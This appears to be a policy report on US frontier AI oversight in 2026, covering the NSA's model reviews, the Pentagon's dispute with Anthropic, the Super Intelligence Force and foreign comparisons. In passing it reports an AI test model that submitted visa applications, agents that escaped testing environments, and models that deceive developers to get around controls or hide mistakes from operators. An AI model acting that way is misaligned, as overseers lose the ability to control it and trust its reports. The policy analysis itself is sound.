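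Later reporting supports Thierer's description of the process. VandeHei wrote in December that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slowed their release, which he compared to "a secret regulatory regime". He also wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, but he did not name them or the officials responsible. If he is right, companies have been accepting decisions that the order gives nobody the power to impose. They may be doing so willingly, since VandeHei reports that they welcomed the NSA's encryption warning, and he regards the cooperation as smart and proactive.

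Smaller developers also complain that they were not among the three companies that commented on the draft framework. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Large companies also have the security staff that a classified review requires. However, Axios reported that the framework would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems, which would spare them the burden of review but also deny them early contact with officials.

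The most developed proposal for reform comes from Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026). Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the necessary expertise can catch an error. This overstates the agency's role in one respect, since the Treasury and CISA share the work on the benchmark. But the objection is strong if the director also sets the threshold, as the order's wording allows. CISA's losses have also left it poorly placed to check the NSA's work.

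Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centers, such as MITRE, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These organizations work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. They already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would test. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would give NIST a task it could do publicly.

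Outside assessors would take up more of the 30-day window, though Liu considers the delay manageable because the centers already hold defense contracts. The assessors would be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI but less independent of the Pentagon, which would choose them and already pays for much of their work. They could catch a technical mistake in the benchmark, such as a task that a model passes by luck. They would be less likely to object that the test covers the wrong risks, or that the NSA wants a low threshold for its own purposes. Assessors chosen by NIST, with the same clearances, would be a stronger check on both problems.

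## The Pentagon as customer and overseer of AI companies, February to December 2026

The Defense Department buys AI from the companies whose models the NSA examines. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Within eight months it was trying to shut Anthropic out of federal business. By October 2026 Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, was designing the system for AI companies to report accidents to the government.

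### Anthropic's two limits

In contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its model Claude to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military alone would decide how it uses AI, and labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Klare writes that the label essentially barred the company from federal contracts, although many agencies kept using Claude.

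Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on autonomous weapons because he thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets with no person involved. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and an AI model can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

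The Pentagon replied that laws already govern weapons and surveillance, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson made a similar argument in 1949, when he told the Atomic Energy Commission that the producer of a weapon should not decide what the consumer needs. The Pentagon had a better claim to speak for voters in its dispute with Anthropic, a private company, than Johnson had in his with the Commission, a public agency whose members the President had appointed.

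Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the Pentagon's side of the talks. In late February he called Amodei a liar on X. His part in the dispute matters more because he did not go back to buying technology afterwards.

### Two designations, two courts

A supply-chain risk is the danger that someone will tamper with a product the government relies on. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The first, a military procurement statute, defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the second, which Congress passed in 2018 for the whole government, refers to "any person". Anthropic challenged the first designation in a federal district court in California and the second in a federal appeals court in Washington.

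The California court ruled in August that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The government may turn down a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but it may not punish a company for stating those terms in public. Retaliation cases depend largely on why officials acted, so public attacks such as Michael's tend to help the company.

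On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A developer trains the model, decides what it will refuse to do and supplies each new version. A company that objected to a mission could in principle build its objection into the next version, and a commander might discover this during an operation. Anthropic had told the courts that it could not alter or switch off a model already running on the military's classified systems, which addresses the risk from the current version but not from later ones.

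The government's argument would apply to any developer, since OpenAI and Google also train and update the models they sell. Anthropic differed because it had publicly said it would refuse certain uses, and the California court had treated its speech as protected. The two rulings are legally compatible because they concern different statutes and questions. In practice, a company may now have the right to state its limits and still lose the business because of what those limits suggest about it.

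The department's conduct also weakens its claim that Anthropic is dangerous. The NSA, part of the same department, was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos models that summer. The government could answer that testing a supplier's model is safer than depending on it in combat.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

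### The June memorandum

While the lawsuits were under way, Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. He signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Three days earlier, an executive order had given the NSA its power over covered models. The memorandum orders defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, use several suppliers, and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

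Several provisions seem to respond to Anthropic. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies, including work done as a subcontractor. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year, for purposes such as testing or sharing intelligence about threats, but must report it to the White House within 30 days. Klare sees the termination rule as a way to stop other companies from doing what Anthropic did.

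The memorandum also forbids national security agencies to use AI for censorship, for promoting an ideology, or for surveillance that breaks the law or lacks authorization. The surveillance limit is narrower than what Anthropic wanted. If the law lets an agency buy location records in bulk, the memorandum does not stop it from using a model to sort them by person. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, but it creates no enforceable rights, so no one can sue over a breach.

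The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which it must then review every year. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group, which favors AI safeguards, welcomed the new guidance and the emphasis on testing. On June 8, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to set legal limits on the Pentagon's use of AI in lethal strikes and surveillance, UPI reported.

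A one-sentence clause rescinding President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had a larger effect on civilian oversight. Biden's memorandum had told the AI Safety Institute to test commercial models for "system autonomy" and, as appropriate, for harm to civil rights. The Commerce Department had already taken these subjects off the institute's task list in 2025, but after the rescission, a later Commerce Secretary who wanted to restore them could no longer cite a presidential instruction.

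The new memorandum went to fifteen officials, but not to the Commerce Secretary. It gave the NSA director, acting for the Defense Secretary, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. The science adviser and the National Cyber Director review these methods before any publication. There is a strong case for giving the NSA this task because it already sets the security rules for systems used in that work. However, NIST, which writes the civilian equivalents, has no assigned role in the review.

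The memorandum also directed the NSA's AI Security Center to help willing AI companies protect their models from "distillation attacks", in which a rival questions a model many times and trains a copy on the answers. The help may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and assistance in vetting employees. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes this protection as offered in exchange for closer partnerships. A company that depends on the NSA to keep out foreign spies has another reason not to dispute a model's designation with the agency.

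### The Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that the document is one page long and carries no penalties. Trump has called it "morally binding", and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

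On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to build on the accord. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). That is mainly civilian work. Four officials lead it:

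- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as chair;
- Emil Michael, from the Pentagon, as a vice chair;
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition;
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal workforce.

Ruberry also lists the Vice President, the Treasury Secretary, Defense Secretary Hegseth and David Sacks as members. Two of the eight members, Michael and Hegseth, hold military seats. The Commerce Secretary, whose department tests the companies' models, is not among the eight.

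The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which runs to February 12, 2027. The Force has no statutory authority or budget, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump can overrule any vote, whatever rule the charter sets for disagreements, so the division of labor is a better guide to influence than the number of seats.

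Clayton runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build the system through which companies warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). This job may be valuable, since the NSA's influence over the disclosure of software flaws seems to come more from running the office that handles submissions than from its single vote.

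### Who hears about accidents

The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders told all AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Anthropic had asked for a rehearing of its case against the Pentagon two days before the Force adopted its charter. The company was now answering to a group whose vice chair had led the negotiations that produced that case. The vice chair's department was arguing in court that Anthropic could not be trusted.

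Anthropic's reports could hurt it in that dispute, because an account of a model that went beyond its instructions would support the government's claim that Anthropic's products are a risk, even if a competitor's model had done the same. This gives the company reason to report as little as it can and to have lawyers write what it does report. Nobody has shown that Michael has misused a report or intends to.

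A jailbreak report is also dual-use. The company needs the details to repair its model, but Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, could use them to get forbidden help from that model or a similar one. It isn't clear that a jailbreak would go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the government's review of whether to disclose software flaws, because it exploits a model's training rather than a coding error. Since the company would usually know of the problem already, the greater danger is that other companies with the same weakness would not hear about it.

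Ferguson, another of the leaders, also has a conflict. He has opened an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments, and he was present when the companies signed the accord. A company may hesitate to confide in an official who is investigating it, whether he comes from the FTC or the Pentagon. Both of Ferguson's jobs involve supervising companies, but Michael's department also wants to buy their products.

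Several members of Congress would send AI incident reports to civilian officials. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have developers report to the Commerce Secretary. Moran also backs a bill that would let the Homeland Security Secretary halt a dangerous model after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. The officials listed for consultation do not include anyone from the Defense Department.

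### A risk report and a deadline for auditors

The Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The report's three areas are, in order, hacking and the protection of critical infrastructure, biological risks and dual-use technology, and "model control and accountability". The second area covers risks that the NSA's hacking benchmark left out. The third is evidence against the claim that bodies led by security officials ignore the danger of losing control of AI systems.

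It is unclear from the phrase "model control" whether the advisers will ask how to keep a capable system from acting against its operators, or only who is to blame when one does. The Force began work after a run of well-publicized accidents, and a group of health or consumer officials would probably have put control on its list that month too. The security officials' presence therefore doesn't explain why the subject is on the agenda, though they did not keep it off. Everyday harms such as discrimination and fraud have no area of their own, just as they had none in the center's 2025 task list.

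On December 3 the Force's leaders and company executives set deadlines for four goals of the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Control standards and board reviews have January deadlines, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Phoenix News (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese site that summarized Semafor's report, adds that the companies must form internal safety teams by the end of December, and that nobody has yet fully defined the "key areas" the new controls will monitor.

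Under this schedule, companies have four weeks to hire auditors and another month to write the internal standards, so the auditors will arrive before they have standards to audit against. The companies choose the auditors and the accord has no penalties, which leaves the auditors in a weak position if they find something serious. One advantage over the NSA's program is that private auditors can work without a classified benchmark. Whether the public sees their findings depends on terms the companies have yet to settle.

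The accord also shows that a military seat does not necessarily make a body more secretive or demanding. Michael is among the administration officials wary of regulation, and the Force's first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account. The Pentagon's representative may push harder for speed than for control.

### Three bills that put civilians in charge

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three broad laws on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

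| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy (discussion draft) | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Control over release | Commerce Secretary may block a model | Every advanced model needs approval first | Government may block a dangerous model |
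| Notable feature | Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Full licensing | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), would go furthest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could effectively ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. The center, which a Commerce Secretary renamed by press release, would therefore become a regulator with its own legal powers, and loss of control would return to its agenda.

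Hashim and colleagues mention no role for the Defense Department or the NSA in any of the three bills. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of the act, which Trahan has since revised, would have had a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security make the rules, license the verification organizations and receive incident reports. The reportable incidents included loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Under the charter of the Super Intelligence Force, warnings of that kind would go into Michael's system.

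A bill that names a civilian regulator can still give the military a voice by requiring the regulator to consult other agencies. Moran's reporting bill would have the Commerce Secretary decide which models it covers after consulting the heads of other agencies as appropriate. This role would fall far below the NSA's present power to designate models in the first section's ranking of seats. The NSA could keep its classified label under any of the three bills, but a civilian would decide whether a model reached the public.

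The regulator would need staff able to use that authority. The Computer Security Act of 1987 also put a civilian agency, NIST, in charge, but it had so few experts that it had to rely on the NSA's. A critique of the July FRONTIER Act raises this concern in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. A small Commerce office that licensed outside verifiers would probably turn to the NSA for threat information and might defer to its judgment as well.

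*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would instead give the military an open role, shared with other agencies. Defense, intelligence and health agencies would work with NIST and the Energy Department's laboratories to set AI hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would publish the levels within six months, and independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. This seems a better use of military knowledge than a secret threshold, although agencies would have to keep some of the reasoning classified.

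None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, and the other two bills have none. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

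### Can a customer police its suppliers?

The best argument for the Pentagon being both customer and overseer is that, as a large customer, it has more reason than anyone to want systems that work, since an unreliable targeting system can kill the soldiers who use it. The June memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, "steerable" and "controllable", and directs agencies to prioritize research on these qualities. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives, which is close to what civilian researchers call alignment.

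The Pentagon's Defense Contract Management Agency already stations staff inside weapons plants to watch the work as it happens. The *Framework* cites this practice and proposes something similar for AI companies.

A customer can also give companies a reason to follow voluntary rules. The Force has no penalties of its own, but one of its vice chairs works for the Pentagon, which can cancel contracts. Suppose a company earns $100 million from a military contract, and reporting an embarrassing accident raises its chance of losing that contract by ten percentage points. Reporting then costs the company $10 million on average. If keeping quiet carries a one-in-five chance that the Pentagon finds out and cancels, it costs $20 million on average, so the company reports.

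The threat of cancellation deters concealment only if the Pentagon is willing to carry it out. If the Pentagon needs the model so badly that it would cancel only one time in four after discovering a concealed accident, concealment costs the company $5 million on average, and it stays silent. The order to give staff the most advanced models without delay tends to increase this dependence, while buying from several suppliers tends to reduce it. The threat means little to Anthropic, which the Pentagon has already shut out. The government would have to use other pressure on it, such as the export restriction that Commerce imposed on its models in June.

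The Pentagon's interests as a customer can also differ from the public's. It replaced its task force on assessing generative AI with an office for rapid experimentation, which suggests that it sometimes puts speed ahead of assessment. The military wants systems that are reliable for its own purposes. Under the memorandum's definition, a model that follows every order from an authorized user is perfectly controllable, even if the order is unwise. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance, for example, applied to a system that would work well.

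The Pentagon's roles as customer and overseer conflict most directly over who can stop a model. If an AI agent starts breaking into other systems, its developer may need to withdraw or change it within hours, and a safety regulator would want the developer to have that ability. The June memorandum treats that ability as a danger because a company could use it to interfere with a mission. It permits changes that the government knows about and approves, so officials could agree on emergency procedures in advance. But unlike a regulator in the Commerce Department, an overseer whose own operations depended on the model would have a reason to delay.

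## How other countries and the United Nations place their militaries, 2023 to 2026

American evidence alone can't separate the effect of the Pentagon's seats from the effect of presidents who wanted the same results. Other governments faced the same AI models in the same years but gave their defense officials different roles. If a military seat affects a body's agenda and secrecy, bodies where the military has a strong seat should have narrower agendas and publish less than bodies where it has a weak seat or none. Five cases make only a rough test, since the governments also differ in their laws and in how many leading AI companies they host.

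### Britain's civilian institute and its security partners

The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry, and has no power to block a model. The taskforce's first advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, alongside AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. GCHQ does much the same work as the NSA but answers to the Foreign Secretary, so her seat was not strictly a military one.

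The UK AI Safety Institute's ties to defense and security agencies grew closer on February 14, 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. Under the plan in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would assess the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defense ministry's research arm. It would also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and on a public-private research partnership described in The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*. The plan gave these partners no vote or veto. The defense laboratory's role is closest to consultation, though the release mentions no duty to consult it.

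Under its new agenda, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", subjects that the US Commerce Department dropped from its own institute's list four months later. In Britain, "security" covered crimes against ordinary people as well as attacks on the state. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes such as making child sexual abuse images with AI, and the release also listed fraud among the risks.

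Kyle also kept the danger of losing control of AI on the agenda. In a statement to Parliament ten days later, he cited a warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also promised that the institute would test models "open or closed", whereas the American framework of 2026 exempts open ones. That July the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. In December 2025 its researchers and their colleagues published an experiment with nearly 77,000 participants in *Science* on how well chatbots change people's political opinions.

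The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* describes the defense laboratory's partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defense and national security. The release supports a narrower reading, because it gives the laboratory only the task of assessing risks. Still, the laboratory also develops technology for the armed forces, so it has a second use for what it learns from testing models, as the NSA does on a larger scale.

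The institute reported on its tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, and it has kept publishing research under its new name. American officials, by contrast, halted their center's reports on particular models in June 2026.

The order of events makes it less likely that the security agencies caused the narrower agenda. GCHQ's director was already an adviser in 2023, and the institute later studied bias in AI models. A minister removed bias from the institute's agenda more than a year later, as the new American administration was attacking AI safety policy. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had always focused on security. If they were right, the renaming mostly removed a minor subject and changed how the government presented the rest.

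### France's defense secretariat

France gave security officials a stronger role. The National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, or INESIA, opened on January 31, 2025. It brings together researchers from four public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, a government unit that supports the regulation of digital companies, and the national measurement laboratory, LNE (2025). The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer the institute. ANSSI is part of the secretariat, so the secretariat also supplies some of the researchers.

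The secretariat works for the Prime Minister, not for the armed forces ministry. ANSSI defends computer networks and does not spy, while France's foreign intelligence service sits under the armed forces ministry. Because the French evaluators don't break into foreign networks, they lack one of the NSA's conflicts of interest, an operational reason to want early access to a model. They could still pass results to the foreign intelligence service.

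INESIA presented its research on December 7, 2026. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four areas: cyberattacks, AI agents, sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and the positions models take on narratives in public debate. All of it is meant to help the state respond to national security risks. Three of the four member bodies also published a technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes that day's release as the institute's first, 22 months after it opened.

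In early 2025 LNE described a broader purpose that included the reliability and performance of models and public trust in them. By December 2026 the program presented at an event was entirely about security. This fits the idea that security officials narrow an agenda, but one event may not cover everything the institute does, and a civilian economic office helps steer it. The program also isn't purely military, since its work on public debate concerns elections and news more than weapons.

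The French government has also moved its overall AI policy toward defense. In June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defense AI an essential security interest, in the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The EU treaties use almost the same phrase for the grounds on which governments may set aside ordinary market rules when buying arms. On October 14 President Macron devoted a whole defense council, a closed meeting of senior ministers and commanders, to AI. Loupia (2026) points out in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* that the National Assembly had still not debated a law on companies' cybersecurity duties in full session, nearly two years after the EU's deadline.

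### The European Union's exemption

The EU exempted military AI from its AI Act of 2024 instead of giving the military a seat in AI governance. The exemption covers AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It depends on the system's purpose, not its operator, so it applies to private contractors as well as armies. The main legal reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The AI Office, which oversees the Act's rules for general-purpose models, is a civilian part of the European Commission.

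The difficulty is that many customers use the same model. Suppose a company trains one large model and sells it to a hospital, a welfare office and a defense ministry:

1. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk". The company must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Having an army among its customers does not release it from these duties.
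2. The systems that the hospital and the welfare office build on the model fall under the Act's rules for particular uses.
3. The targeting system that the ministry builds on the same model falls outside the Act.
4. If the ministry later lends that system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to the new use.

The gap is in the third step. If the ministry's engineers discover that the model hides its mistakes from its operators, nothing in the Act obliges them to tell the AI Office or the hospital. The company must report serious incidents, but the ministry can classify an incident before the company learns of it. The Act's military exemption mentions AI systems but not the models underneath them, so it is also unclear how the Act applies to a version trained only for armed forces. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that civilian and military applications are unusually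 close in modern AI, so shared models are likely to be common.

The EU provides the best evidence on where the focus on catastrophic risks comes from. In 2025 independent experts, working with the AI Office, wrote a code of practice for companies with general-purpose models. It names four risks that companies with the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A civilian process under a law that excludes the military produced a list much like those of the British and French institutes. This focus probably comes more from what the models can do and what AI researchers fear than from defense officials.

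Everyday harms were better covered in the EU because the AI Act has separate rules for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare decisions, where discrimination is a main concern. The code's drafters could therefore concentrate on catastrophes without leaving those harms unaddressed. When the US Commerce Department removed subjects from its institute's list, no comparable federal AI law covered them.

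Security officials still have an indirect role in the European system. A defense secretariat helps steer INESIA, whose work, according to ANSSI, also supports the application of the AI Act, even though the Act excludes defense.

### China's policy of fusion

China's national strategy of "military-civil fusion" aims to share technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces rather than keep the two separate. The government's AI development plan of July 2017 called for AI technology to move both ways between them and for common military and civilian AI standards. Under a standardization law revised the same year, the state is to promote suitable civilian standards in defense work and turn suitable military standards into civilian ones.

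The military also received seats in the office that the Ministry of Science and Technology announced in November 2017 to carry out the AI plan. Of the office's 15 member organizations, two were departments of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and a third was the office in charge of military-civil fusion. The rest were mostly civilian ministries and scientific bodies.

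Other agencies wrote the rules for AI services that the public uses. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the measures on generative AI in 2023. None of the seven is military, though one runs the police. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that developers must check for, starting with content that violates official political values and going on to discrimination and intellectual property violations. The civilian agencies had their own reasons to control speech, and their rules combined a broad agenda with strict political control.

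These documents are better evidence of intentions than of practice. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in a 2021 study for the Center for a New American Security that American debate often treats military-civil fusion as more complete than it is. Membership lists of standards committees would not establish military influence either, because a military university's delegate might speak for the armed forces or might simply know the subject. Only the drafts and minutes could show whether the delegate changed a standard. The Communist Party directs the armed forces and the civilian ministries, so an officer's seat may add little to the influence that party leaders already have.

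### The United Nations' non-military domain

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI by consensus on August 26, 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who write an annual report, and the other is a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) confines both to "the non-military domain".

That limit grew stricter during the negotiations. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) used "non-military" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind the two bodies. The third, dated June 24, added that the resolution itself did not cover military AI, a change that Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* highlighted. The United Nations draft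 of July 17 extended the limit to the "activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the Assembly adopted nearly the same words. The panel may write briefs on any subject it chooses except military AI.

The limit applies only to the panel's subjects. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The resolution bars UN employees and allows no more than two members from any one country or employer, but it does not bar a scientist who works for a defense ministry. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, so the panel has more formal independence than the American center.

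Governments discuss military AI elsewhere, including in a group of government experts in Geneva that has debated autonomous weapons since 2017 under a treaty on conventional arms. The group works by consensus, so any government can block a proposal for specific treaty rules, and none exist yet. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that defense officials led the first efforts to regulate such weapons, with little input from scientists, and that proposed definitions often depend on extremes such as "full autonomy", which would exclude most weapons now in use. The UN panel includes experts who could explain that problem, but its terms prevent it from doing so.

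### What gets published, and what moves elsewhere

| Body | Defense or security role | Main subjects | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Defense laboratory and GCHQ's cyber center as partners, without a vote | Weapons, hacking, crime, loss of control | Research, including findings on named models |
| France's INESIA | Prime Minister's defense secretariat shares the steering | Hacking, AI agents, biology and chemistry, information manipulation | Technical report in December 2026 |
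| EU AI Office | None; the law exempts military uses | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation | Rules and guidance; company risk reports mostly stay confidential |
| China's AI plan office (2017) | Two military departments among 15 members | AI research and industry | Plans, but not its deliberations |
| UN scientific panel | None; its terms exclude military subjects | Risks and benefits, from safety to human rights | Annual report, without UN approval |

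Bodies with security ties are not always more secretive. Britain's institute has a defense partner, but it has published more about how individual models behave than the EU's AI Office, which has no such partner. European companies send their risk reports to the office in confidence, and the code calls for a public summary only where it would help to assess or reduce the risks. Commercial secrecy can keep test results private even when the military is not involved.

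Britain and France also have a reason to publish that the United States lacks. Neither can compel the American companies that build most of the strongest models, so much of their influence depends on showing expertise, while the United States can use contracts and export controls. Boursorama describes the French effort as an attempt by a country far behind in building models to gain influence in AI security. But published reports are an incomplete measure, because outsiders can't count the findings that governments exchange privately. Kyle promised that the British institute's research would be "shared with our allies".

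Excluding the military protects the UN Dialogue's civilian agenda. Governments can discuss human rights and poorer countries' access to computing power there without first settling an argument about weapons. They probably would not have agreed by consensus to a panel with authority to examine their arsenals. But the exclusion did not secure lasting support from the United States, which in February 2026 was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members.

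It also moves decisions that affect civilians to places where civilians have less say, and the EU's shared models are the clearest example. A national parliament could close that gap without giving the military a seat on the AI Office. It could require its defense ministry to tell the office about dangerous behavior in any model that civilians also use, leaving out mission details. The EU probably can't impose that duty itself while national security remains the responsibility of member states. A ministry would also resist revealing a weakness in a model its own forces depend on, much as intelligence agencies resist disclosing software flaws.
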